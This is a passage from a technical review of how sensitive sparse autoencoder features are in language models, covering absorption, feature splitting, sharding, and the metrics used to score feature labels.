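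They then show the 15 examples, with the activating tokens marked, to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. They ask it for new samples that keep whatever the examples have in common and vary only where the examples vary. They also tell it that a feature's activation on a token depends only on the text up to that token. They generate all ten new texts in one request because separate requests gave less varied results. The sensitivity score is the share of the ten that activate the feature.

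In early experiments, adding an automatically written label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers attributed this to labels that were too general and imprecise.

The score is meaningful only if the generated texts resemble the examples. To check, people compared 102 texts with a feature's activating examples, without knowing each text's source. Of these, 62 were generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, 24 were real activating texts and 16 were texts generated for some other feature. The annotators rated 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the real ones "indistinguishable" from the examples. They judged only one of the 62 failed texts to be unrelated. They rated all 16 texts from other features as unrelated or weakly related, so leniency does not explain the high ratings.

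The comparison uses only 24 real texts, so each one changes the result by about four percentage points, which is too coarse to show that the generated texts are as good as real ones. Two of the paper's three authors also worked on the annotation. Even so, most of the failures seem to be genuine misses, as far as a reader can tell. But a reader might overlook a property that the feature depends on, such as a word's position in the sentence, in which case the feature would be consistent but hard to describe.

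Some misses come from the way the texts were written. In about 30% of the texts, five or fewer tokens came before the word meant to activate the feature, and features failed more often on these texts. Eight features with high interpretability scores had a sensitivity of zero, and the researchers think the short lead-in may explain three of these cases.

The method also derives the concept from texts on which the feature already fires. If a feature labelled "harmful requests" fired only on requests about weapons, all 15 examples would be about weapons, and so would the ten new texts. The feature could score 1.0 while missing every request about poison or fraud. A high score therefore means that the feature fires reliably on the kinds of text in its examples, which may cover less than its label does. The brain sciences feature could have done well on this test. The examples also lean towards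 strong activations, so the new texts mostly test the concept as it appears in strongly activating text.

### Interpretable features that often stay silent

Tian and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 features from an SAE in Gemma Scope, a collection that Google trained on its open Gemma 2 models. This SAE has about 1 million features and takes activations from the middle of the 2-billion-parameter model as input. After filtering, 2,061 features remained. Most scored well, but the scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

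They compared these scores with an automated interpretability score from *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs. For this score, a language model writes a label for a feature, and a judge uses the label to predict which of 14 sequences activate the feature. Ten of the sequences are random, two are the strongest examples, and two come from a sample weighted by activation. A score of at least 0.9 therefore requires at least 13 correct predictions.

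Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.24. This is not surprising, because random sequences rarely contain the concept, so the 14 sequences in the interpretability test seldom include a case where the concept is present and the feature does not fire.

With only ten texts per feature, some features will score low by chance. If a feature would fire on 80% of texts like these, and the ten texts are independent, it has about a 3% chance of scoring 0.5 or less. Its chance of scoring 0.2 or less is about 1 in 13,000, so chance cannot account for the 23 lowest-scoring features. By this measure, low sensitivity affects a minority of features, since the 82 low-scoring features are about 6% of the interpretable features tested.

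### What the filters exclude

That 6% applies only to features that passed two filters. Tian and colleagues needed 15 activating texts from 2 million tokens, which excludes rare features. They also required a feature to fire on at least 90% of its own shortened examples. This excludes features that need more than ten tokens of earlier text, such as a topic introduced several paragraphs earlier, because they would fail on the generated texts for that reason alone.

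The results cover only the features that passed both filters, on average 49% in SAEs of about 65,000 features and 21% in the largest SAEs, which have about 1 million.

Whether a feature counts as rare depends partly on the corpus. Paulo and colleagues ran an SAE of about 131,000 features on 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens, and 15% of the features never fired. When they used text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. A sensitivity test on an unsuitable corpus could therefore leave out features that would be easy to test on another corpus.

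### Whether wider SAEs miss more

Researchers often want wider SAEs because more features can capture finer concepts and improve reconstruction. Tian and colleagues compared 29 Gemma Scope SAEs and found that mean sensitivity fell as width rose. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 in SAEs with about 1 million, so the average share of misses roughly doubled. The decline remained when they reweighted the features to give every SAE the same mix of frequent and rare ones, and when they changed the cut-off for the shortened examples.

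The measured decline may be too small, because the filters exclude more features from wider SAEs. If the excluded features are less reliable than the rest, the true decline is larger. But many of them may just need more context, and their sensitivity on full passages is unknown.

The evidence from smaller SAEs is less clear. Tian and colleagues also tested seven types of SAE, including the type used in Gemma Scope, at widths between about 4,000 and 65,000 features, and report that sensitivity fell with width in all of them. But in a table in their appendix, the average sensitivity after filtering is 0.984 for the narrowest SAEs on Gemma and 0.978 to 0.986 for the widest, which is almost no decline. That column may instead show how often features fire on their own shortened examples, since a filter that requires 90% would produce averages like these. The Gemma Scope results are the stronger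 evidence.

Width may also not be the direct cause. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features on each input and set the rest to zero. They measured sensitivity with paraphrases. If A(x) = 1 means that the feature fires on text x, and x′ is a paraphrase of x, then

sensitivity = average of P(A(x′) = 1) over all x with A(x) = 1

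They divided the features by how often they fire, and called those that fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs rare. When width rose from 3,072 to 12,288 and k from 32 to 128, the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of common features fell only from 0.998 to 0.956. They then trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of k. The table gives the average sensitivity of rare features for each combination.

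| Setting varied | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| k (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

In these SAEs, rare features became less reliable when the SAE could use more features at once (a larger k), but width made almost no difference. The researchers' explanation for this drop is that, with a large k, the last feature included and the first left out have nearly equal scores, so a small change in wording can swap them.

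This does not contradict the Gemma Scope result, because those SAEs were between 5 and more than 300 times as wide. In another test in the paper, on Gemma-2-9B, k stayed at 64 while width rose from 16,384 to 65,536. The sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.672 to 0.647, which suggests that width alone has a small effect.

The two papers disagree about how the number of active features affects sensitivity. Tian and colleagues found that, at a fixed width, SAEs with more features active per token had higher average sensitivity. Huang, Jiang and colleagues found the reverse for rare features. Part of the difference may come from the test Huang, Jiang and colleagues used. They averaged a text's activations over all its tokens and gave the SAE that single vector, although they had trained the SAE on individual tokens. Their "rare" features are also quite common by the standards of a million-feature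 SAE. Running both tests on the same SAEs would help show whether the tests or the SAEs cause the disagreement.

The choice of texts also had a large effect. For rare features, the same SAEs of width 12,288 scored 0.585 on the first collection of source texts but 0.467 on a second. This drop of about 12 points is larger than the 6.5-point drop between the narrow and wide SAEs on the first collection. A sensitivity score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which texts were used.

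### The same meaning in other languages and scripts

Paraphrase tests can show whether a unit depends on wording as well as meaning, but they start from text on which the unit fires, so they cannot reveal parts of the concept on which it never fires. Translation changes the form much more than paraphrase does. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A program can convert one into the other without loss, so a sentence can change script while its language, wording and meaning stay the same.

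The test used 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations, in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Claude wrote paraphrases, and native speakers checked and corrected them. Karne ran the sentences through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which of 16,384 SAE features were active on each sentence's final token at several layers.

A feature qualified for a given sentence if it fired on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase, which suggests it responds to meaning. Its Neuronpedia label also had to describe content, not spelling or language. Karne then tested the feature on other versions of the same sentence, and the table shows how often it failed to fire.

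| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as they missed reworded English. That ratio probably overstates the effect of language, because the features were chosen for firing on English and Russian. They missed Serbian about twice as often as Russian. Comparing the two Serbian scripts is fairer, since neither was used to choose the features. At layer 53, misses were 1.35 times as common in Cyrillic as in Latin script, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.23 to 1.48. At layer 16 there was no clear difference.

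The features stayed inactive on unrelated sentences 77% to 96% of the time, so they were not firing on everything. Labels from a different language model gave almost the same ratio between the scripts, and smaller Gemma models showed the same pattern.

Karne found that the ranking of the misses matches how common each form probably is in training data. English makes up 40–45% of web pages in a large public crawl, Russian 6–7% and Serbian less than 0.3%. Serbian websites seem to use Latin script more than Cyrillic. The study did not vary the training data, so frequency is only a plausible explanation for the misses.

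Some of the missed sentences in the table don't contain the labelled concept. Karne read 60 misses and found that the label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples in 92% of them, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58%. In one clear miss, a feature labelled "mice" fired on a sentence about diabetic mice in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. Another feature, labelled "emergency preparedness", missed the Cyrillic version of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but the label gives little reason to expect it to fire on that sentence in any language.

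So the miss rates include both cases where a feature doesn't fire on its concept in another script and cases where the label never described what the feature responds to in the sentence. The second kind makes the rates less useful as measures of the labels' sensitivity. Multiplying the rates by 58% would not correct them, because some of the hits must also be on sentences without the labelled concept. The check was small, and Karne did it alone, knowing the script and layer of each case.

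Reading only the final token could also exaggerate the number of misses. A feature that fired on the Cyrillic word for "mice" in the middle of the sentence, but not on the final token, would count as a miss. It would have been a hit under dataset filtering, which counts a firing on any token. Cyrillic Serbian also takes about 15% more tokens than the same text in Latin script, though Karne found that differences in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in how much the two scripts' active features overlapped.

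## Why a unit stays silent when its concept is present

A feature can miss an instance of its concept because another feature fires there instead. The SAE may then represent the concept well even though no single feature does. How the features divide the concept determines whether a narrower label, a group of features or a different SAE would remove the misses.

### Families that share a concept

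Other features fire on some of the Arabic text that the Arabic script feature, A/1/3450, misses. In random examples of Arabic text, Bricken and colleagues found five places where A/1/3450 did not fire on the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"). Another Arabic feature, A/1/3134, fired in exactly those places. A/1/3399 fires on the first token of letters split across tokens, which A/1/3450 usually skips.

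When a letter is split into two tokens, the model has to predict the rest of the letter after the first token, but can predict a new letter after the second. For example, A/1/1016, a feature in the Hebrew family, fires on the token that begins most Hebrew letters and promotes the tokens that complete them. Bricken and colleagues think this feature may explain some of the main Hebrew feature's misses.

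In the dictionary of 512 features, a single feature, A/0/45, seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. In the dictionary of 4,096 features, three features together cover the same tokens. A/1/2357 fires mainly on letters and A/1/2364 mainly on digits. They promote nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit feature gives digits much less weight. This is because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit hardly ever follows a single-digit token.

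The rule behind the third feature, A/1/1544, was not obvious at first. The clue was that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces. Its strongest examples contain base64 that decodes to readable text, while those of the other two features do not. Labelling all three features "base64" would correctly describe what makes them fire but overstate how much base64 each one covers.

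Sometimes a unit misses its concept and no other feature fires in its place. The DNA feature is the only one in its dictionary devoted to DNA, and it may stay silent on the first few tokens of a sequence, presumably because the evidence for DNA is still too weak. Adding more features to a DNA detector would not recover those misses.

### Splitting in larger dictionaries

The number of base64 features grew with the dictionary, from one among 512 features to three among 4,096 and many more among 16,384. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. In the smallest dictionary, a feature that fires on "the" in mathematical prose promotes general words such as "denominator" and "remainder". The largest has a version of this feature for machine learning text, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier". Another of their dictionaries contains more than a hundred features that respond mainly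 to "the" in different contexts.

One hypothesis is that the network has clusters of similar features with nearly parallel directions, and that a small dictionary approximates each cluster with one broader feature. If so, no dictionary size is correct, and a small dictionary summarizes a large one. However, the features don't form a clean tree across sizes, because they can both split and merge as the dictionary grows.

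Feature splitting lowers sensitivity only if the label stays broad. If three features divide a concept equally, each has a sensitivity of about 33% under the broad label, but a label for its own third could raise that to nearly 100%. Chanin and colleagues found a concept split between two features in an SAE on Gemma-2-2B. One fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and the other on those that start with a capital "L". They do not consider this split a problem in itself, since both features are easy to identify.

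Feature splitting can do more harm when no general feature remains. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks. The network may use the general category, which then has no single corresponding feature in the larger dictionary.

### Absorption and the price of an extra unit

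Absorption makes a general feature stay silent on some instances of its concept. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes an SAE design for hierarchies of features, gives the example of a dictionary with one feature for female names and another for "Lily". Training is likely to push the general feature towards firing on female names except "Lily".

The penalty on activity causes a unit to stay silent when its concept is present. The word "short" always starts with S, so the narrow concept never occurs without the broad one. Chanin and colleagues compare two ways for an SAE to represent the word. Let S be the direction for "starts with S" and *short* the direction for the word itself, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other, and let the network's activation on the word be their sum.

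| | Separate features | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "starts with S" feature | S | S |
| Direction of the "short" feature | *short* | *short* + S |
| "Starts with S" feature's activation on "short" | 1 | 0 |
| "Short" feature's activation on "short" | 1 | 1 |
| Reconstruction | S + *short* | S + *short* |
| Sum of activations | 2 | 1 |

The reconstruction is perfect either way, but the absorbed version costs half as much on this word. Chanin and colleagues also prove that every intermediate step towards absorption lowers the cost. Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The "short" feature's direction is *short* + δS, and the general feature's activation on "short" is 1 − δ. Averaged over all tokens, the penalty from the two features is

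penalty = p(short) × (2 − δ) + p(other words that start with S)

Training can therefore reduce the penalty by increasing δ all the way to 1, for any narrow concept that ever occurs.

The proof lets the "short" feature's direction grow longer as it takes on the S part. Many SAEs fix the length of every direction at 1, so the "short" feature has to fire at √2 (about 1.41) to give the same reconstruction. This is still less than 2, but the reduction is smaller than in the proof.

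Suppose 5% of tokens start with S and 0.1% are the word "short". If the feature for "short" absorbs the general starts-with-S feature, so that the general feature stops firing on that word, the sparsity penalty falls from 0.051 to 0.050 and the general feature's sensitivity falls from 100% to 98%. If the dictionary had features for enough individual words to cover 60% of the S tokens, absorption on all of them would cut the penalty from 0.08 to 0.05 and sensitivity to 40%. Specificity would stay at 100% in both cases. A wider dictionary has room for more narrow features, which is one reason to expect sensitivity to fall with width.

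Chanin and colleagues tested the argument on artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The team then made one concept, present in 5% of inputs, occur only alongside a more general one, present in 25%. The feature for the general concept stayed silent whenever the narrower concept was present, which was a fifth of the general concept's instances. The feature's direction still matched the general concept perfectly, so inspecting the direction alone would not have revealed the fault.

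Absorption can also be partial. When the general concept varied in strength, the general feature fired at 1.00 on the general concept alone and at only 0.22 when the narrow one was present too. With the general concept at three quarters of its usual strength, the general feature did not fire at all. Some weak activations may therefore fall on correct instances of the label. Partial absorption also appeared when the narrow concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

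Absorption also occurs without a penalty on activation strength. A batch TopK SAE, which instead limits the number of active features, showed the same pattern, because each slot that absorption frees can go to another feature. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that absorption is stable because it turns a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. In that view, absorption is a form of splitting in which one part covers the cases that none of the other parts cover.

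In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use the word for a different effect, in which a family such as apple, banana and pear collapses into one "fruit" direction. They give the penalty λ above which this collapse lowers the loss as α²k/(k − 1), where k is the number of family members present and α is the size of each member's difference from the shared direction. The formula matches a simple comparison in which one shared feature has a loss of λ plus an error of kα², and k separate features have a loss of kλ. Here the narrow concepts lose their features, whereas in the "short" example the general feature goes silent.

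In a TopK SAE, a feature can also be silent because features unrelated to its concept have higher activations. If k is 64 and 64 other features have higher activations on a passage, a feature for the passage's topic outputs zero even if its own activation was positive before the TopK step. Zhang and colleagues call this rank interference in their analysis of concepts as sets of inputs.

### The first-letter experiment

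To look for absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues used a concept with an exact answer, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with two solved examples followed by "dog has the first letter:" and recorded the residual stream activations at the word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a concept in the activations. They then found the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's direction and compared how well the two detected the letter in words held back from training.

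The comparison covered all the Gemma Scope residual stream SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. Scores varied widely, and no SAE matched the probe. The probe uses the same activations as the SAEs, so its success shows that the information was available. On average, the best SAEs had 25 to 50 active features per token in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half, but the best number differed between letters. The sparsest SAEs did best on rare letters such as Z.

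The team traced why feature 6510, in an SAE on layer 3, misses the word "short". The feature seems to detect words that start with S, and its F1 score, the harmonic mean of specificity and sensitivity, is 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Instead, feature 1085 fires, as it does on other forms of the word. Its direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly and so adds a similar amount of the S direction.

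Two interventions showed that the model relies on the part of feature 1085 that lies along the probe's direction. Setting the feature to zero reduced the correct letter's lead over the others far more than removing any other feature did. Once that part had been removed, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the SAE, and not just the label, is at fault. The label "short" is also incomplete, since the feature passes the word's first letter to later layers.

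To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues took the words that the probe classified correctly and on which all the main features for the letter were silent. For each word they estimated how much every active feature contributed to the model's answer. A word counted as absorbed if the most influential feature had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and led the next feature by at least 1.0 in its effect on the logits. The absorption rate is

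absorption rate = absorbed words / words the probe classifies correctly

The absorption rate rose with SAE width and sparsity, varied widely between letters and showed no clear pattern across layers. Every SAE tested had some absorption, including TopK SAEs and SAEs trained for the study on small Llama and Qwen models.

The researchers consider the rate an underestimate because it leaves out words where several features absorb the letter together and words where the main feature fires weakly. The measurement also stops at layer 17, because by then the model has moved the letter to the last token of the prompt, and changing the activation on the word has little effect. Spelling may be unusually prone to absorption, however, because every word has a first letter and many words have features of their own. The experiment does not show how often absorption keeps a feature for a subject such as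 neuroscience from firing on relevant words.

The team also switched off the feature for a word's true first letter and switched on the feature for another letter. In the best SAEs this often changed the model's answer, but it worked completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce that pattern, because switching off the general letter feature does nothing to a word whose own feature supplies the letter.

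### Sharding

An SAE's encoder determines when a feature fires, and the feature's direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses "sharding" for features that have nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. Zhang and Wang imagine an SAE with several colour features, each firing only when colour coincides with some unrelated property, such as a grammatical role. Whenever colour matters, exactly one of them fires.

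SAE training does not discourage two features from sharing a decoder direction if they never fire together, because their total sparsity penalty is no larger than that of one feature firing on the same inputs. If two features had the same encoder weights, the SAE could merge them and get the same reconstruction with a smaller penalty.

The main example comes from a TopK SAE with 65,536 features on the small model Pythia-160M. Feature 41902 fires on "the", and feature 46571 fires on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". The cosine similarity is 0.74 between their directions and 0.21 between their encoder weights. On 192 held-out texts, the first fired on 316 tokens and the second on 57, and only seven of those tokens were the same. If a researcher labelled both features "determiner" and counted only the 366 tokens on which at least one fired as determiners, the sensitivity would be 86% for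 the first and 16% for the second.

Zhang and Wang then tested whether the two features have the same effect. They wrote 20 prompts that lead up to a noun, such as "The committee's primary", and kept the 18 on which neither feature fired at the last token. Adding a small amount of either feature's direction at that token raised the logit of "aim" as the next word, by 0.56 for one feature and 0.61 for the other. The average increase was 0.47 larger than for control features with unrelated directions. But they chose "aim" after exploring the features' effects and measured only that word, so the test shows that the two features share one effect, not that they are interchangeable.

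To estimate how common the pattern is, they took pairs of features whose directions had a cosine of at least 0.7 and sorted them by how much their firings overlapped. They did the same for comparison pairs with a cosine below 0.3, chosen to fire about as often.

| Firings of the two features | Aligned directions | Unaligned controls |
|---|---|---|
| Largely separate | 21.5% | 80.0% |
| One largely inside the other | 15.3% | 1.2% |
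| Nearly the same | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| Partial overlap | 33.3% | 16.7% |

Two features usually fire separately, so the 21.5% is not a rate of sharding. Most of these pairs may have little in common beyond their directions. Zhang and Wang gave a language model the contexts in which the separately firing pairs were active, without saying which pairs were controls. The model consistently identified two subclasses of one broader concept in 15.8% of the aligned pairs and 3.3% of the controls. In one aligned pair, one feature fired on "they" and the other on "he" or "she". For about half of the pairs, the model did not have enough evidence to judge.

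Under a stricter screen that also required dissimilar encoder weights, the pattern appeared in 2.6% to 3.8% of aligned pairs, depending on the number of features active per token. Among SAEs with fewer than 50 features active per token, 56% had at least one such pair. Sharding seems to occur in many SAEs but to be uncommon within each.

The 15.3% is not a rate of absorption either. When absorption is complete, the general feature does not fire on the absorbed word, so the two features' firings are separate rather than nested. The pair in the "short" example probably would not have qualified for the comparison, because the two features' directions are far from parallel.

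The determiner pair could equally be ordinary splitting, since articles and possessives are sensible subclasses that a label can name. Sharding is a bigger problem when the contexts are as arbitrary as in the colour example, because no short label would describe when each feature fires.

### Groups of features and trained probes

When a concept is split across several features, the simplest remedy is to treat them as one detector that fires whenever any of them does. Adding a feature to the group cannot lower sensitivity, but it also adds that feature's false alarms. For base64, three features together detect what one feature detected in the smaller dictionary.

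Zhang and colleagues study a rule that requires every feature in a group to fire. This rule can improve specificity, but it misses any instance of the concept on which one of the features is silent.

Grouping features so that the group fires whenever any member does works for splitting but much less well for absorption. Chanin and colleagues trained probes restricted to the k most useful SAE features, with k from 1 to 15. For the letter L, adding a second feature raised the F1 score by about 0.08, because the two features covered different letter cases (upper and lower). Where a letter had not split, each extra feature typically added less than 0.01. This fits absorption, since a feature for a single word recovers only that word's tokens. In the invented corpus above, adding the "short" feature would recover 2% of the S words, and reaching the rest could take hundreds of features.

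Another way to detect a concept is to add up every active feature's contribution along the concept's direction. Chanin and colleagues propose a version of their absorption measure that uses these contributions, which would also work in late layers and could count several absorbing features together. The sum would catch "short" because it includes the S part of feature 1085. But finding the concept's direction requires a trained probe, and the sum is then that probe applied to the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE adds information about which features supply the concept on each input.

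The first-letter results favour the probe for detecting a known concept when labelled examples are available. Its success does not prove that the model uses the information the probe reads, so the researchers also tested the effect of removing features. Another limitation is that a probe finds only what someone thought to look for. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that nobody had set out to find, one for base64 that encodes text, by asking why one feature had become three.

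### SAE designs meant to reduce absorption

Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing an SAE's width or sparsity is unlikely to eliminate absorption. They suggested, among other things, training a second SAE on the directions of the first. Other researchers had used this method to break an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". It might also reveal the letter absorbed by the "short" feature. The label of that narrow feature could then be corrected, but the general feature would still not fire.

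A Matryoshka SAE instead changes the training so that the dictionary consists of nested levels, each of which has to reconstruct the input by itself. Suppose the "starts with S" feature is in the first level and the "short" feature is not. On the word "short", the first level has a squared error of 1 if the general feature fires and 2 if it does not. If the sparsity penalty is λ per active feature, absorption still lowers the penalty by λ in the full dictionary, but it now adds 1 to the error of the first level. Absorption therefore reduces the total loss only if λ is above 1, rather than at any λ above zero as in an ordinary SAE.

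This protection works only if the general feature enters at an earlier level than the narrow ones. If both first appear at the same level, the general feature can go silent on the narrow concept without worsening reconstruction, as in an ordinary SAE. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity also declines with width in Matryoshka SAEs. Their test counts misses of every kind, so it does not show how much of the remaining decline is due to absorption.

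## Scores that combine specificity and sensitivity

Two SAEs with tens of thousands of features each are easier to compare using one score per feature than two, so most evaluations combine specificity and sensitivity or replace both with a measure of how well a label predicts activations. The information lost depends on the score's formula and on which inputs the researcher tests, and the choice of inputs often matters more.

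### Prevalence and balanced test sets

The invented unit from the opening section fires on 1,200 tokens in a million, and 700 of those carry the concept, so its specificity is 58%. Suppose a researcher tests it on a balanced set of 1,000 tokens with the concept and 1,000 without. It fires on about 700 of the tokens with the concept. In the full corpus, it fires on 500 of the 999,000 tokens without the concept, or 0.05%, so the researcher should expect 0.5 false activations among the 1,000 test tokens without it. The specificity on this test set is 700 out of 700.5, or 99.9%.

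The unit is the same in both cases, but the prevalence of the concept is 50% in the test set and 0.1% in the corpus. In both, the unit fires on 0.05% of tokens without the concept, but the corpus has 999 such tokens for every token with the concept. The formula used to convert the buffet neuron's results gives this unit's specificity at other prevalences from that rate and its 70% firing rate on tokens with the concept.

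| Share of tokens with the concept | Specificity of the same unit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 93% |
| 0.1% | 58% |
| 0.01% | 12% |

The researcher could convert the balanced result back to the corpus, but only with a good estimate of how often the unit fires on tokens without the concept. If none of the 1,000 such tokens in the test set activates the unit, the rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the unit's specificity could then be as low as 19%. Reading a few hundred of the unit's firings would give a much better estimate of its specificity.

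Balancing the test set on the unit's activity, rather than on the concept, hides misses instead of false alarms. Suppose the researcher takes all 1,200 tokens that activate the unit and 1,200 random tokens that don't. The measured specificity is still 58%. But only 300 of the 998,800 tokens that don't activate the unit carry the concept, so the sample should contain about 0.4 misses on average, and sensitivity appears to be 99.9% when it is 70%.

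### F1, intersection over union and accuracy

The simplest combined scores use the four counts of hits, false alarms, misses and correct silences:

accuracy = (hits + correct silences) / all inputs

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

intersection over union = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

Accuracy is nearly useless for rare concepts. The invented unit has an accuracy of 99.9%, but so would a unit that never fired. F1 and intersection over union (IoU) ignore true negatives, so a large number of irrelevant tokens cannot raise them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two always rank labels in the same order.

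F1 and IoU also have the same value whether the unit is treated as a detector of the concept or the label as a predictor of the unit, which avoids the confusion over "precision" and "recall". But they don't show which kind of error a unit makes. With the raised threshold, the invented unit has a specificity of 97%, a sensitivity of 29% and an F1 of 0.45. A unit with the two percentages swapped would have the same F1 but many more false alarms.

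### Scores that cover every threshold

The area under the ROC curve (AUC, earlier called AUROC) avoids choosing a threshold because it measures only how well activations rank inputs with the concept above inputs without it. Ties count as half. Average precision, which approximates the area under the precision-recall curve, also covers every threshold. It starts at the highest threshold and lowers it step by step, multiplying each gain in sensitivity by the specificity at that point:

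average precision = Σ (sensitivityᵢ − sensitivityᵢ₋₁) × specificityᵢ

For the invented unit, the raised threshold contributes 0.29 × 0.97, the low threshold contributes 0.41 × 0.58, and counting every remaining token as a firing contributes 0.30 × 0.001. The sum is 0.52.

| Score for the invented unit | Corpus, 0.1% prevalence | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 58% | 99.9% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 70% |
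| Accuracy | 99.9% | 85% |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| IoU | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Average precision | 0.52 | 0.85 |

AUC does not change with prevalence, so it is convenient for comparing scores across datasets, but it can stay high when the concept is rare and false alarms outnumber hits. Average precision falls in that case, but only if the test set has a realistic share of inputs without the concept.

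AUC can also be computed in the other direction, to measure how well the label predicts whether the unit fires. If each input either fits the label or doesn't, this AUC equals balanced accuracy, the average of the share of firings that fit the label and the share of silent inputs that don't. Misses, where an input fits the label but the unit stays silent, then have little effect on the score, because a few hundred of them among nearly a million silent tokens hardly change the second share. A reported AUC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its direction.

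### Correlation with simulated activations

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested labels by having a language model predict activations from them. As Zhang and Wang describe the method, GPT-4 reads five 64-token excerpts that strongly activate a neuron, with the activations rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and writes a label for the neuron. GPT-4 then receives only the label and new text, and predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations. The team labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and about 1,000 of the labels scored 0.8 or higher.

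They also checked the score by replacing a neuron's activations with the predicted ones inside the network and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. They compared this change with the one caused by fixing the neuron at its average value. They concluded that correlation was a reasonable proxy for this test, which takes more compute.

Random-only scoring uses five random text excerpts, while top-and-random scoring uses five of the excerpts that activate the unit most strongly and five random ones. Random excerpts give an unbiased picture of the unit's behavior, but five of them contain only 320 tokens. A unit that fires on 0.12% of tokens would not fire on any of them about two-thirds of the time, leaving no activations to correlate.

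Top-and-random scoring ensures that the sample includes some firings, but its random half is too small to catch many errors. For the invented unit, a sample of 320 random tokens would contain a false alarm about one time in seven and a miss about one time in eleven. The score therefore depends mostly on whether the label fits the strongest excerpts.

A July 2024 EleutherAI post on scoring labels describes a feature that fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Given the label "stop", the simulator predicts that the feature fires on every "stop". These predictions can still correlate highly with the feature's actual activations, although most uses of the word do not activate it.

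Bricken and colleagues adapted the method for their 4,096-feature SAE. According to Zhang and Wang, they combined the strongest examples with random samples from across the activation range. Oikarinen and colleagues list Bricken and colleagues' score as a Spearman correlation, which compares the ranks of the activations instead of their values. Sampling across the range includes weak firings, so a label that fits only the strongest ones scores lower. It does not add many misses, because the extra examples are also firings.

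### Detection and fuzzing

The EleutherAI post proposed two cheaper, simpler tests. In detection, a language model reads a label and a mixed batch of five passages, and picks out those that should activate the feature. For each feature, the researchers used 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of the activation distribution, and 20 random passages that did not activate it. In fuzzing, every passage activates the feature, and some of its tokens are marked. The marks are on the activating tokens in 50 passages and on randomly chosen other tokens in 20, and the model picks out the passages that are marked correctly.

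A model that answered yes for every passage would be right on 50 of 70, or 71%. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which gives such a model 50%. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores correlated with simulation scores at 0.61. Simulation needed about 24,000 prompt tokens for five examples, compared with fewer than 800 for detection or fuzzing.

Sampling equal numbers of passages from each tenth of the activations gives weak activations their proper weight. Labels fit the weakest activations worst, especially in SAEs with fewer features. The test can therefore detect poor specificity, although a passage still passes if the concept appears far from the token that activates the feature. Fuzzing was meant to detect this, but the scoring model was very poor at recognising passages in which the wrong tokens were marked. The researchers suspected that the task was too hard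 for it.

Detection gives much less information about misses, because its 20 silent passages are chosen at random. The researchers acknowledge that random counterexamples are a weak test of whether a label is too broad. The three candidate labels from the earlier Eiffel Tower example illustrate the problem. The table treats single tokens as test items and assumes a perfect judge.

| | "the Eiffel Tower" | "Paris" | "places and travel" |
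|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 16% | 37% | 88% |
| Sensitivity | 66% | 3% | 0.07% |
| Balanced accuracy, as in detection | 58% | 68% | 91% |
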